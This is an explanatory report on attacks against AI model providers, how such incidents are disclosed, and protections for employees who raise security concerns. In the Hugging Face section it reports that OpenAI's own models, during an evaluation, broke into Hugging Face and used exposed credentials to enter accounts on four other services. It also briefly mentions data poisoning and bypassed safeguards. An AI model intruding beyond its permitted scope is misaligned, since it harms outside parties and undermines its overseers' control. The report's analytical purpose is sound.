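# Whistleblower protection and public disclosure of cyberattacks on large language model providers

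## What can be attacked at a language model provider, and who finds out

A large language model is an AI system that learns from huge quantities of text to write, answer questions and produce computer code. Providers are companies that develop these models and offer them to others; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They face attacks from criminals, competitors, foreign states and sometimes their own staff. A successful attack raises the questions of what the provider should tell authorities, customers and the public, and what protection a worker should have for telling them when the provider has not.

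A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at an organisation to someone able to act on it. Retaliation is the employer's punishment for the report, such as dismissal, demotion, legal threats or the loss of equity, the company shares that often make up a large part of an AI engineer's pay. A report is a protected disclosure if the law forbids the employer to punish the worker for making it.

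A security incident is any event that compromises a provider's systems, data, code or models, whether or not anyone comes to harm. A breach is a security incident in which someone gains unauthorized access. Both can happen without an attacker. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025) describe a fault in Vertex AI, Google's service for running models, that sent some customers' responses from certain third-party models to the wrong recipients. Google discovered the fault on 23 September 2025 and published the bulletin four weeks later.

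### What an attacker can go for

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers it has learned. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI, describes the weights as essentially a single computer file, and says that obtaining it is equivalent to training the model without spending hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief would still need computers to run the model. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, are more cautious. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes them as saying that in some cases the weights would give a thief the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says an attacker's most likely immediate target is the weights of a finished model.

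The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and noted that security is uneven across companies.

The closest case since then was at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies and does not itself develop leading models. Fireworks detected an intrusion on 6 October 2026 and at first reported no sign that anyone had reached models or training data, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that a month later Fireworks announced that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts ("secrets" here means passwords and access keys). A more detailed account,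 *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* by 杨 (2026), describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights. A customer's half-trained model is very different from a leading provider's flagship model, so the finding of Bengio and colleagues still stands on the public record to November 2026.

A competitor may want a provider's source code, training methods and research results more than the model file. The intruder who got into OpenAI employees' internal discussions in 2023 found material of this sort. Providers also guard their models' reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before its answer, because a rival could train on them. In October 2026 the security firm Xint described a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. Townsend (2026) explains in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that the flaw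 let researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another, which could have made it cheaper to train a competing system on the stronger model's output (distillation).

Distillation often involves no break-in. Anthropic has accused three Chinese firms of opening more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using them to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. By September 2026, three US agencies had attributed such campaigns to six China-based companies, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). These campaigns copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats extraction through the public interface separately from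 theft by insiders or outsiders.

Attackers can also steal customers' conversations and account data. Between July and November 2026, researchers at Dragos, a security firm, submitted about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained a unique web address and a decoy login credential, so any later use would show that someone had read the prompt. Strangers opened the addresses and used the credentials (BagheeraAltered, 2026, *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*). According to *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026), attackers had been stealing prompts from three companies that host models, and OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to such hosts, responded by removing 125 connections from its list of those eligible for a no-retention guarantee.

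An attacker who wants to use a model rather than steal a copy can target the running service. They usually do this with a stolen access key, the password a customer's software uses to call the model. Security firms call the practice LLMJacking. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a case in which a thief supplying a resale service made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours. The provider's machines worked as designed throughout, and the customer whose key was stolen was left with nearly a million dollars in charges.

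Unauthorized users can also get in by means other than keys. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* relays a Bloomberg report that a contractor's employee accessed Mythos and let colleagues in too. Anthropic had restricted the model because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The group reportedly guessed the model's online location from naming patterns exposed in a hack of another company. They could query Mythos, which is much less access than having its weights.

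An intruder can also alter data or models without stealing anything. For instance, if he adds doctored texts to the training data, the finished model might write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. Hugging Face, a public library of models and datasets, had to consider tampering after an intrusion in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone had altered its public models.

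Attackers can use suppliers' software to get round a company's defences. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had issued Fireworks a key to a shared data store. An attacker got the key after Fireworks exposed it, found more credentials in the stored records and moved through Cursor's internal tools. On 29 October 2026, the attacker placed a doctored copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, the copy stayed there for about 11 hours, reached at most 5,000 users and tried to install a backdoor on their machines. The users thought they were installing Anthropic's product, but nothing in that account suggests a break-in at Anthropic.

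### The model and the company around it

Attackers can target the model itself, by stealing its weights or research secrets, distilling it or tampering with it, or they can target the provider or its customers, by stealing conversations, account data or access keys. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) draw the same distinction in *Position*, where they classify privacy incidents. When chats leak because someone has compromised the provider, they list the model's role as "Model not directly involved". Either kind of attack can come through a supplier's software. Headlines about hacked AI companies usually don't specify which kind occurred, although the two are very different for users.

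When an attacker steals users' conversations, those users are harmed directly and can respond, for example by changing every password they pasted into a chat. Theft of the model's weights leaves users' accounts intact and the service running as before, so users have nothing to change. The danger is to people who may never have used the product, because whoever holds the weights can run the model without the provider's monitoring and without an account the provider could close. Tampering with the model affects all users, since their answers come from the altered model, but they have no practical way of noticing.

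The type of attack also determines who will press for an explanation. Customers complain and may sue when they get a surprise bill or their chats leak, but no one complains when an attacker copies a file.

### Who learns of an incident, and how it gets out

A few people in security normally find out first. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that building a model takes many teams, so many people have access to the weights, and describes a dedicated team that continuously monitors who has access and how they use it. That team would see an unusual transfer. The news then goes to the head of security, the executives and the lawyers, and to the board if the executives pass it on. At any of these steps, someone can decide not to tell anyone else.

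Outsiders sometimes learn of a compromise before the company does. The security firm Wiz warned Northflank, a platform for running software, on 30 October 2026, and Northflank told its customers to assume that every key they had stored with it was compromised.

A company can let the news out in three official ways, which ordinary speech tends to run together:

- Reporting is telling an authority about an incident, usually in confidence.
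- Notification is telling the people or organisations directly affected.
- Public disclosure is telling everyone.

A provider can tell the authorities, its affected customers or the public about a theft without telling the others. Fireworks told all three, though not at once. It went to law enforcement, published bulletins and contacted customers, but the news took time to reach the people whose words were in the files. Fireworks detected a second intrusion on 24 October. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Notion, an office software maker that used Fireworks to analyse its customers' AI chats, heard on 2 November. According to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*, Notion first believed that only synthetic test data was involved, learned on 6 November that the data might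 include real records, and began writing to its own customers on 9 November, sixteen days after Fireworks detected the second intrusion.

Attacks and security flaws can also become public unofficially, through outside researchers, the press, the attackers or employees. Researchers uncovered the prompt thefts and the OpenAI flaw. After the July intrusion at Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) confirmed that the same attackers had also got into a customer's software at Modal Labs, a cloud company that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had named in its account. Fortune credited Reuters with the first report. Criminals who want a ransom often publicise a theft themselves.

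Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent was responsible for its breach, but it did not know which model was behind the agent. OpenAI then disclosed that the intruders were its own models, which it had been testing, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI (2026) published a statement and began a review under its Safety and Security Committee.

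Most of these routes depend on traces that a theft of weights does not leave. Decoy credentials catch people who read prompts, and the use of stolen keys appears on the account holder's bill, but copying a weights file leaves no evidence outside the provider. A state that has acquired a rival country's best model has good reason to keep the theft secret. Journalists need a source, who would probably be an employee. So if no law requires the provider to disclose the theft, outsiders may learn of it only through an employee.

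Employee protection and disclosure rules depend on each other. A duty to disclose is hard to enforce if the only people who could reveal a violation risk their jobs by doing so. Employee protection often covers only reports of unlawful conduct, so it may not cover an employee who reports that a provider kept quiet about a breach it had no legal duty to disclose.

It also affects how to read the finding that no weight theft was on the public record by December 2025. The record would look the same if no theft had occurred, if a provider had kept one secret, or if a provider had never noticed one. A whistleblower could help only in the second case. Disclosures by other companies in the business are weak evidence about what a provider would do after a theft that no customer would notice. *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists nine platforms for AI developers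 that disclosed incidents in October alone, and with later additions Infobae puts the count at 14. But many of those attackers were after customers' keys, which the customers then had to replace, so the companies could hardly have stayed silent.

### The test case

A single hypothetical case makes it possible to compare laws that use different terms. Intruders copy the weights of an unreleased model but take no customer data, and nobody has been harmed. Management decides not to disclose the intrusion, but one engineer knows about it.

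The stolen model is unreleased, so it has no users who might notice the theft, and the public may not know it exists. *Certified Safe* points out that thieves can take a model that is trained but not yet in use. No customer data was taken, so laws about personal information barely apply. Nobody has been harmed, so the engineer can report only a danger. The thief's identity is left open here, but *AI Emergency Preparedness* works through a similar scenario in which the thief is a foreign state. *Certified Safe*, drawing on RAND's research, warns that even large investments in security may not keep out the best-resourced states.

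The engineer could go to the board, a regulator, a lawyer or a journalist, or do nothing. Under each law, the questions are whether the provider must tell anyone about the theft and whether it may punish the engineer for telling someone.

There are several kinds of evidence on these matters. Case reports show what happened at particular companies, but only in cases that became public. The text of a law or bill shows what the engineer could claim, but not how a court would treat the claim. Audits and surveys of company policies are better evidence of what companies promise than of what they do. The statistical studies and experiments come from other industries, so applying them to AI companies requires a separate argument. Design proposals give reasons for doing things a certain way but seldom include results.

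## Attacks on providers and what the public was told, 2023 to 2026

### The breach OpenAI kept to itself

Early in 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of how the company designs its AI. The public learned of it more than a year later, in July 2024, from the New York Times. The Times report, republished by The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), relies on two people who knew about the incident and spoke anonymously.

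The details came from an online forum where employees discussed OpenAI's newest technologies. The intruder did not get into the systems where the company builds and keeps its models, so on this account he took neither weights nor source code. The discussions could still be useful to a competitor, since reading why an approach failed may save its researchers from trying it. The Times did not report which discussions he had read, so outsiders can't judge how much he learned.

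In April 2023, OpenAI's executives held an all-hands meeting in the company's San Francisco offices and told staff that an internal forum had been hacked. They also told the board, as a spokesperson confirmed to Jackson (2024) for *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

The two sources told the Times that the executives kept the news from the public because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives did not call the FBI, the sources said, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government and therefore not a threat to national security.

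The first reason makes sense if disclosure is meant to let people protect themselves, since no customer would have needed to change a password. But it would also justify silence about far more serious thefts, including the one in the test case.

The second reason seems weaker to me than the first. The executives decided for themselves whether the hacker worked for a foreign state, without consulting the agency whose job is to find out. A hacker with "no known ties" to a government may still have ties and be hiding them.

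In the executives' defence, the stakes looked lower at the time. In June 2024 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times that it would probably not be hugely harmful to society if someone else owned her company's latest technology. She was talking about the technology itself, while the 2023 intruder had only read conversations about such technology. This defence is harder to make in 2026, when Anthropic restricts access to a model because of its hacking ability.

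Some employees took the breach more seriously than the executives did. They feared that China or another adversary could steal the company's technology in the same way, and one of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, sent the board a memo about security. He later alluded to the breach on a podcast, but the Times was the first to report the details. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) confirms that OpenAI had not made the breach public.

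After the story was published, OpenAI told Jackson that it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue". The statement did not give the date of the intrusion, describe the flaw or identify the intruder.

The executives told the whole company at the all-hands meeting, but the public did not find out for more than fourteen months. Employees may have kept quiet because they agreed with the decision or because they were afraid to talk. The Times report doesn't show which.

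Another OpenAI security problem became public that same week, and much faster. On 2 July 2024 an outside engineer, Pedro José Pereira Vieito, posted that the ChatGPT app for Mac stored users' conversations unencrypted. Morris reports that OpenAI had fixed it by 5 July. The two cases aren't strictly comparable, because this was a flaw rather than an attack, but as an outsider Vieito needed nobody's permission to post.

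### Two insiders and the prosecutors

In March 2024, federal prosecutors accused a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two start-ups in China. According to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, the indictment alleged that he had uploaded more than 500 confidential files over about a year. The files concerned the data centres where Google trains its models. The article does not mention model weights.

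Google learned of some of the uploads in December 2023, and an internal investigator questioned Ding. He allegedly replied that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. He soon booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Google then learned that he had presented his own company at an investor conference. The FBI obtained warrants to search his house and his Google Cloud account. Agents arrested him on 6 March 2024, and the public learned of the case that day.

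Google's spokesperson said the company had "quickly referred the case to law enforcement" (SFist, *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google*, 2024). There was good reason to keep quiet in the meantime, because an announcement could have warned the suspect before the FBI searched his house. The investigation therefore accounts for some of the two to three months between Google's discovery and the arrest.

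In late September 2026, OpenAI's security team found a recording device inside a television in an executive conference room, and the company went to the FBI. On 9 October, US authorities arrested a 35-year-old engineer in the case who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. ABP Live's *Saudi National Arrested For Planting Recording Device At OpenAI San Francisco Office* reports that OpenAI and the Justice Department announced the case on a Tuesday after the arrest, which would be 13 October at the earliest.

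Prosecutors allege that security cameras recorded him near the room several times, although he was not authorised to attend meetings there, and that the security team found a second device in his bag. It is unclear whether the first device captured anything. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that he had improperly accessed or extracted weights, source code or customer data. That statement covers computer files, but not the plans and conversations that a microphone in an executive conference room would pick up.

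In both cases the company called in law enforcement, and criminal charges then made the matter public. A confidential report to the authorities can therefore lead to public disclosure even when the company never planned any. OpenAI's decision in 2023 not to contact the FBI also made disclosure less likely, because it reduced the chance of an investigation and so of charges that journalists could read.

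Prosecutors are an incomplete source of news, however, because they need a suspect they can name and, usually, arrest. A hacker working from abroad for a foreign government may never face charges.

### Hugging Face speaks first

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face differs from the other cases because the attacker was a provider's own system. Its timeline is also the best documented. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf told Reuters that the intrusion began on Saturday 11 July and lasted until 13 July (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*).

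Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services use. The company had told law enforcement and advised all users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. It was still working out whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data, and promised to directly contact anyone affected.

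The company published before it knew the full extent of the damage. The intruder had moved through its internal systems over a weekend, and the company's list of improvements included an alert that would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its existing alerts did not reliably do so.

The post said the unidentified model behind the attacking agent could have been a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or a freely downloadable one without any. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said the company had suspected that the attack came from a leading AI lab, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*. Leaving that suspicion out of the post was probably sensible, because the company could not yet prove it.

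On 21 July, OpenAI attributed the attack to its own models. How it found this out is disputed. Two people familiar with the matter told Satter and colleagues that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had published its post. Staff found clues in OpenAI's logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and the two companies first spoke on or around 20 July, after Hugging Face had called the FBI.

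OpenAI wrote that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. It also acknowledged that Hugging Face had stopped the intruder and begun investigating before the two companies were in contact. A spokeswoman told Reuters that its reporting contained "several inaccuracies", but did not respond when the reporters asked what they were.

The two versions can both be true, since OpenAI's staff could have read the post and then found the evidence in their own logs. Reuters could not establish what prompted them to look. If it was the post, this is a strong example of the value of public disclosure, because Hugging Face did not know who owned the agent and so could not notify the owner privately. The post would have reached the one company that could identify the attacker. But the evidence for that sequence comes from anonymous sources, and OpenAI disputes parts of the report.

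OpenAI titled its first statement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". Few readers would guess from this title that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI was much plainer in the text, where it said that its models were responsible, called the incident unprecedented and described its findings as preliminary.

Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that other AI executives were calling on OpenAI to release more details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions at a round table the day before. Brockman said the company was still investigating. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date.

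On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the incident. It said it would continue to notify the services' owners directly, and it did not publish their names. One name became public within a day. *How OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, identifies Modal Labs as one of the four services. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said that a customer had left its software open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform was not compromised.

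OpenAI had some reason to leave out the names of the four services. Modal's executives stressed that nobody had hacked Modal, and a bare list of names would have suggested that someone had. OpenAI had also seen no evidence of wider harm to the services or to their other accounts. But outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for this, because they did not know which services to ask.

OpenAI published its full account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an accompanying technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the behaviour of AI models, published their own investigation the same day. OpenAI had asked outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of events.

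The August account changed some of the detail. In July OpenAI had blamed a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" one. A week later it said the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. In August it wrote that a research model had been the main driver of the incident. Someone who read only the first statement would have known roughly what happened but not which model was mostly responsible. The benefit of hearing five weeks earlier seems to far outweigh that gap, provided the company keeps correcting the record as OpenAI did here.

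### Researchers who broke in and then published

Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the security flaws they find. In 2026, two such searches got much further into leading providers' systems than the public might have expected.

On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's statement about Hugging Face, researchers at the security start-up Hacktron gained access to OpenAI's private code. They used a flaw in the third-party software behind OpenAI's community forum to get into employees' accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. One of those accounts was linked to the company's code store. To prove they had access, the researchers proposed a harmless change to the code. They say they then stopped immediately and told OpenAI, without studying or downloading any code.

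OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of the report and paid $6,500. In a blog post quoted in CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*, Hacktron wrote that it got from its first discovery to the code in less than 72 hours. CBS, writing on Friday 18 September, dates the post to "Sunday", which would be 13 September, while Tom's Hardware cites a post on X from the 18th. The public therefore heard about the break-in from the people who had carried it out, 50 to 55 days afterwards.

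Hacktron's researchers could have read the code, which is more sensitive than the employee discussions of the technology that the 2023 intruder read. Most of what the public knows about the incident comes from Hacktron, which sells security testing and benefits from the attention, but the payment and the quick repair suggest that OpenAI took the finding seriously.

A seven-week delay is not obviously too long. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher first tells the company about a flaw and publishes after an agreed time, so that criminals don't learn of it before it is fixed. The forum software came from another company, Discourse, which had to make its own fix. Publishing early might have exposed other forums that used the same software.

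Neither the quick repair nor the modest payment shows whether anyone had got in the same way before Hacktron. Researchers can prove that a vulnerability exists, but only the company's records can show who else has used it.

In October, a start-up called Cathedral broke into some of Anthropic's systems through business software from an outside supplier. Cathedral's founders had worked at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a now-defunct US government cost-cutting body. The start-up's AI agents obtained meeting transcripts, salary information, job offers and workplace messages on Slack, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* reports that some of the messages discussed advanced AI models. This material was similar to what an intruder saw at OpenAI in 2023.

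The Washington Post first reported the intrusion on 26 October, the date given in 24 Chasa's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic*. The Post had seen a draft of Cathedral's report, which was already circulating inside the US government. Anthropic confirmed the intrusion and said it had informed federal officials.

Anthropic disputed several points in Cathedral's account. It said Cathedral had reached only a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems and had not accessed source code or model weights. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it had cut off access the same day, and that it had no evidence that anyone else had used the same weaknesses. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the company's bug bounty rules by failing to disclose everything Cathedral had done.

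Part of this dispute is about when to start counting. Cathedral's "less than 12 hours" covers the time its AI agents needed. Anthropic points out that Cathedral had spent days trying to get through Anthropic's software before it turned to the supplier's product. TechRadar's account is consistent with both, since it describes human researchers failing for a few days before the agents succeeded.

The charge about the rules matters more. If a tester holds back part of what it did, the company has to reconstruct the rest from its own logs, and its assurances to customers are only as reliable as those logs. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. Both companies also have money at stake. Cathedral sells cyber operations to the US government, and Anthropic is preparing to offer shares to the public.

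Anthropic acknowledged that Cathedral had obtained contact details and basic account records of some customers and partners. That alone would have been a reason to go public by the standard OpenAI's executives applied in 2023. It is unclear whether Anthropic had written to those customers and partners before the Post's story appeared.

### How long each disclosure took

The table shows the number of days between when the company learned of the incident and when the public did. The Hugging Face case has two rows because two companies had something to disclose.

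| Case | Company knew | Public learned | Delay in days | Who told the public | What was withheld or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal forum | By April 2023 | 4 July 2024 | At least 431 | New York Times | Date, method, intruder's identity |
| Google engineer | December 2023 | 6 March 2024 | 66 to 96 | Prosecutors | The whole case, until the arrest |
| Hugging Face, as victim | About 13 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 | About 3 | Hugging Face | Its suspicion of a leading lab |
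| Hugging Face, as OpenAI knew it | 18–19 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 2 to 3 | OpenAI | Names of four other services |
| Hacktron at OpenAI | About 25 July 2026 | 13 September 2026 | About 50 | Hacktron | Whether others had used the flaw |
| Recording device at OpenAI | Late September 2026 | 13 October 2026 or later | At least 13 | OpenAI and the Justice Department | Whether it recorded anything |
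| Cathedral at Anthropic | Unclear | 26 October 2026 | Unclear | Washington Post | Full extent, which the two sides dispute |

The figure for the 2023 breach is a minimum because it is counted from the last day of April 2023, and the executives must have known about the breach before they called the staff together.

OpenAI has both the longest and the shortest delay in the table. In 2023 it was the only party with both the facts and any reason to publish them. In July 2026 Hugging Face had already publicly disclosed the attack, the FBI knew about it, and others were looking for the culprit, so OpenAI risked being named by someone else if it stayed silent. The company's attitude to openness may also have changed in those three years, but that alone can't explain the difference.

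Counting from the day a company knew also makes companies that are slow to notice an attack look faster than they were. OpenAI issued its statement two or three days after it learned of the intrusion, but ten days after the intrusion began. The effect is larger for Google. Prosecutors say Ding began taking files about three years after he joined in 2019. Counted from then, the public waited well over a year, roughly as long as it did for the OpenAI breach. A disclosure deadline that runs from discovery does nothing to shorten the delay before discovery, and it could give a company a reason not to look too hard.

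An early announcement may also be incomplete. Hugging Face took about three days to say that something had happened, but OpenAI's technical report did not come out until 26 August, 46 days after the intrusion began. Hacktron took about as long but published the break-in and its explanation together. An early warning is more useful to users who need to replace an access token, while other companies need the explanation to fix the same weakness. The table has only one column of days, so it does not distinguish between the two kinds of disclosure.

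The reasons for delay also differed. Hacktron waited for companies to finish repairs, and Google waited for the FBI to make an arrest, so both delays had an end point. OpenAI's executives had reasons in 2023 that would not expire. The intruder had taken no customer data from that forum, and that would not change, so nothing would ever have prompted them to publish.

### Attacks that nobody has disclosed

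The table can include a breach only after it has been publicly disclosed. In June 2024 it would have had one row, for Google. It would have omitted the OpenAI breach, which had the longest delay before disclosure, even though everyone at the company's all-hands meeting knew about it.

Recent years may look better than they were because incidents that are still secret are missing from the table. If an intruder broke into a provider on 1 January 2026 and the company kept it quiet for 431 days, the public would not hear about it until 8 March 2027. Any 2026 incident that is already public must therefore have a shorter delay. Delays fell from more than 400 days in the first row to 50 or fewer in the 2026 rows with known dates. Providers may have become more open, but the same fall would appear if they had not changed at all. Finding out would require checking in a few years how many 2026 incidents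 came to light late.

For the same reason, the cases can't show what share of attacks providers disclose. The total number of attacks is unknown, so the seven cases in the table could be most of the serious incidents at these companies or a small fraction of them.

Case reports are also poor evidence of motive. The executives' reasons in 2023 are public only because two people described them to a reporter. In the other cases, the explanations come mostly from spokespeople and official statements, and a company that kept quiet to protect its share price would be unlikely to say so.

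In each incident from 2026, someone outside the provider knew about it and had a reason to talk. Hugging Face wanted to warn its users, Hacktron and Cathedral wanted to advertise a success, and the Justice Department had a defendant to prosecute. In the 2023 breach, the only outsider known to have the facts was the intruder. That breach stayed secret the longest, and it came out because two people spoke anonymously to a newspaper. One case can't establish a rule, but this one is the closest to the test case, in which one engineer knows instead of a whole company.

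## Employees who raised security concerns, and what happened to them

The two people who told the New York Times about OpenAI's 2023 breach stayed anonymous, so the company had no one to punish. Other employees raised concerns under their own names, and several lost their jobs. In each case, the employee and OpenAI disagree about why.

### A memo to the board

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on keeping future AI systems from causing serious harm. In 2023 he wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". Three people familiar with the memo described it to Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express. He worried that China could infiltrate OpenAI, study its technology, and benefit from its research without having to do it.

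He shared the memo with some board members later that year, after the intruder had got into OpenAI's internal discussions. The board oversees the executives, so it could act on his warning.

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, at the same time in April 2024. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that the company accused both men of leaking after an internal investigation, but that it was not clear what they had supposedly leaked.

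According to The Star, Aschenbrenner told the Times that OpenAI said it dismissed him for leaking information unrelated to the breach, but that the real reason was political. He has said that he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the dismissal had nothing to do with the memo, The Daily Beast reports.

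He accepts that he gave a document to outsiders. The dispute is over whether the document was sensitive and whether sharing it was the real reason the company fired him. Publishing the document would settle only whether it was sensitive. A company can punish an employee for a real breach of its rules more harshly than it would have punished a colleague who had never annoyed the board.

The dismissals may also have had a motive unrelated to security. Silicon describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who reportedly played a key role in the attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, and the two dismissals were among the first known staffing changes afterwards. Aschenbrenner calls his dismissal political, which could as easily refer to his alliance with Sutskever as to the memo. Izmailov has no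 known connection with the memo, which makes it slightly less likely to explain both dismissals.

Aschenbrenner's position looks stronger on the question of OpenAI's security. In its defence, the company told Reuters that the 2023 intruder had reached only Slack channels open to all staff, but Reuters' sources say the intruder took details of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. If both accounts are right, those channels held material that a competitor would want.

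### The price of leaving

In 2024 OpenAI also discouraged criticism from people it had not fired. According to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), the company gave departing employees exit papers with very broad confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses. These indefinitely barred anyone who signed from criticising OpenAI, even if the criticism relied only on facts that were already public. Employees who refused to sign stood to lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned.

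Here the company threatened to reclaim pay for work already done, whereas companies normally threaten to withhold something a worker hopes to get, such as a severance payment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, stood to lose nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit papers because he wanted to remain free to warn the public about the technology he had helped build. He was not trying to report a particular incident. After the press reported on the papers in May 2024, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the clauses. Bourgeois later said the company had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees that month.

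This is the best-established case of the group because neither side disputes the essential facts. The terms were in writing, and OpenAI withdrew them only after the press coverage. Bullock and Arnold point out that one company's promise does not legally prevent it or any other AI company from proposing similar terms in the future.

The public would not know about the people these clauses silenced most effectively, because those who signed and kept quiet drew no attention. The clauses may have some bearing on why OpenAI's staff kept the 2023 breach to themselves for fourteen months, since anyone who left on these terms in that period had a financial reason not to complain about it publicly. The Times published its story some weeks after OpenAI released its former employees from the clauses, but the timing is weak evidence of a connection, because nobody outside the Times knows who the sources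 were or whether they had ever signed anything.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Nine of the people behind it were from OpenAI, according to a New York Times report in the NZ Herald. The group wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as quoted in NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. They also complained that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

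The letter asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and not to retaliate for such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. To set up an anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. To support a culture of open criticism, in which employees may take such concerns to the public as well as to those three, as long as they protect trade secrets.
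4. Not to retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other ways of raising them have failed.

OpenAI's retreat in May had partly met the first request. The fourth would matter most to the engineer in the test case. Information about a theft of model weights is confidential, so a freedom to criticise that excludes secrets would not let the engineer reveal it. The fourth request would allow the engineer to disclose the theft, but only after trying the board or a regulator without success.

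The letter described risks in general terms and did not mention the 2023 breach, which was not yet public. Some signatories may have known about it, since OpenAI had told its whole staff.

### The complaint about confidentiality terms

A month later, in July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, saying they had filed a related complaint about the company's severance, non-disclosure and employee agreements. They alleged that the agreements were illegal because they could penalise workers who took concerns to federal regulators, according to a Washington Post report in Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). In the seven-page letter, they accused OpenAI of violating the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law passed after the 2008 crisis, according to NM Political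 Report's *Luján, others, request info on OpenAI allegations*.

This went further than the complaint about non-disparagement. A contract that stops former employees from talking to a regulator is much harder to defend than one that stops them from giving a competitor the company's secrets, which it has an obvious interest in protecting.

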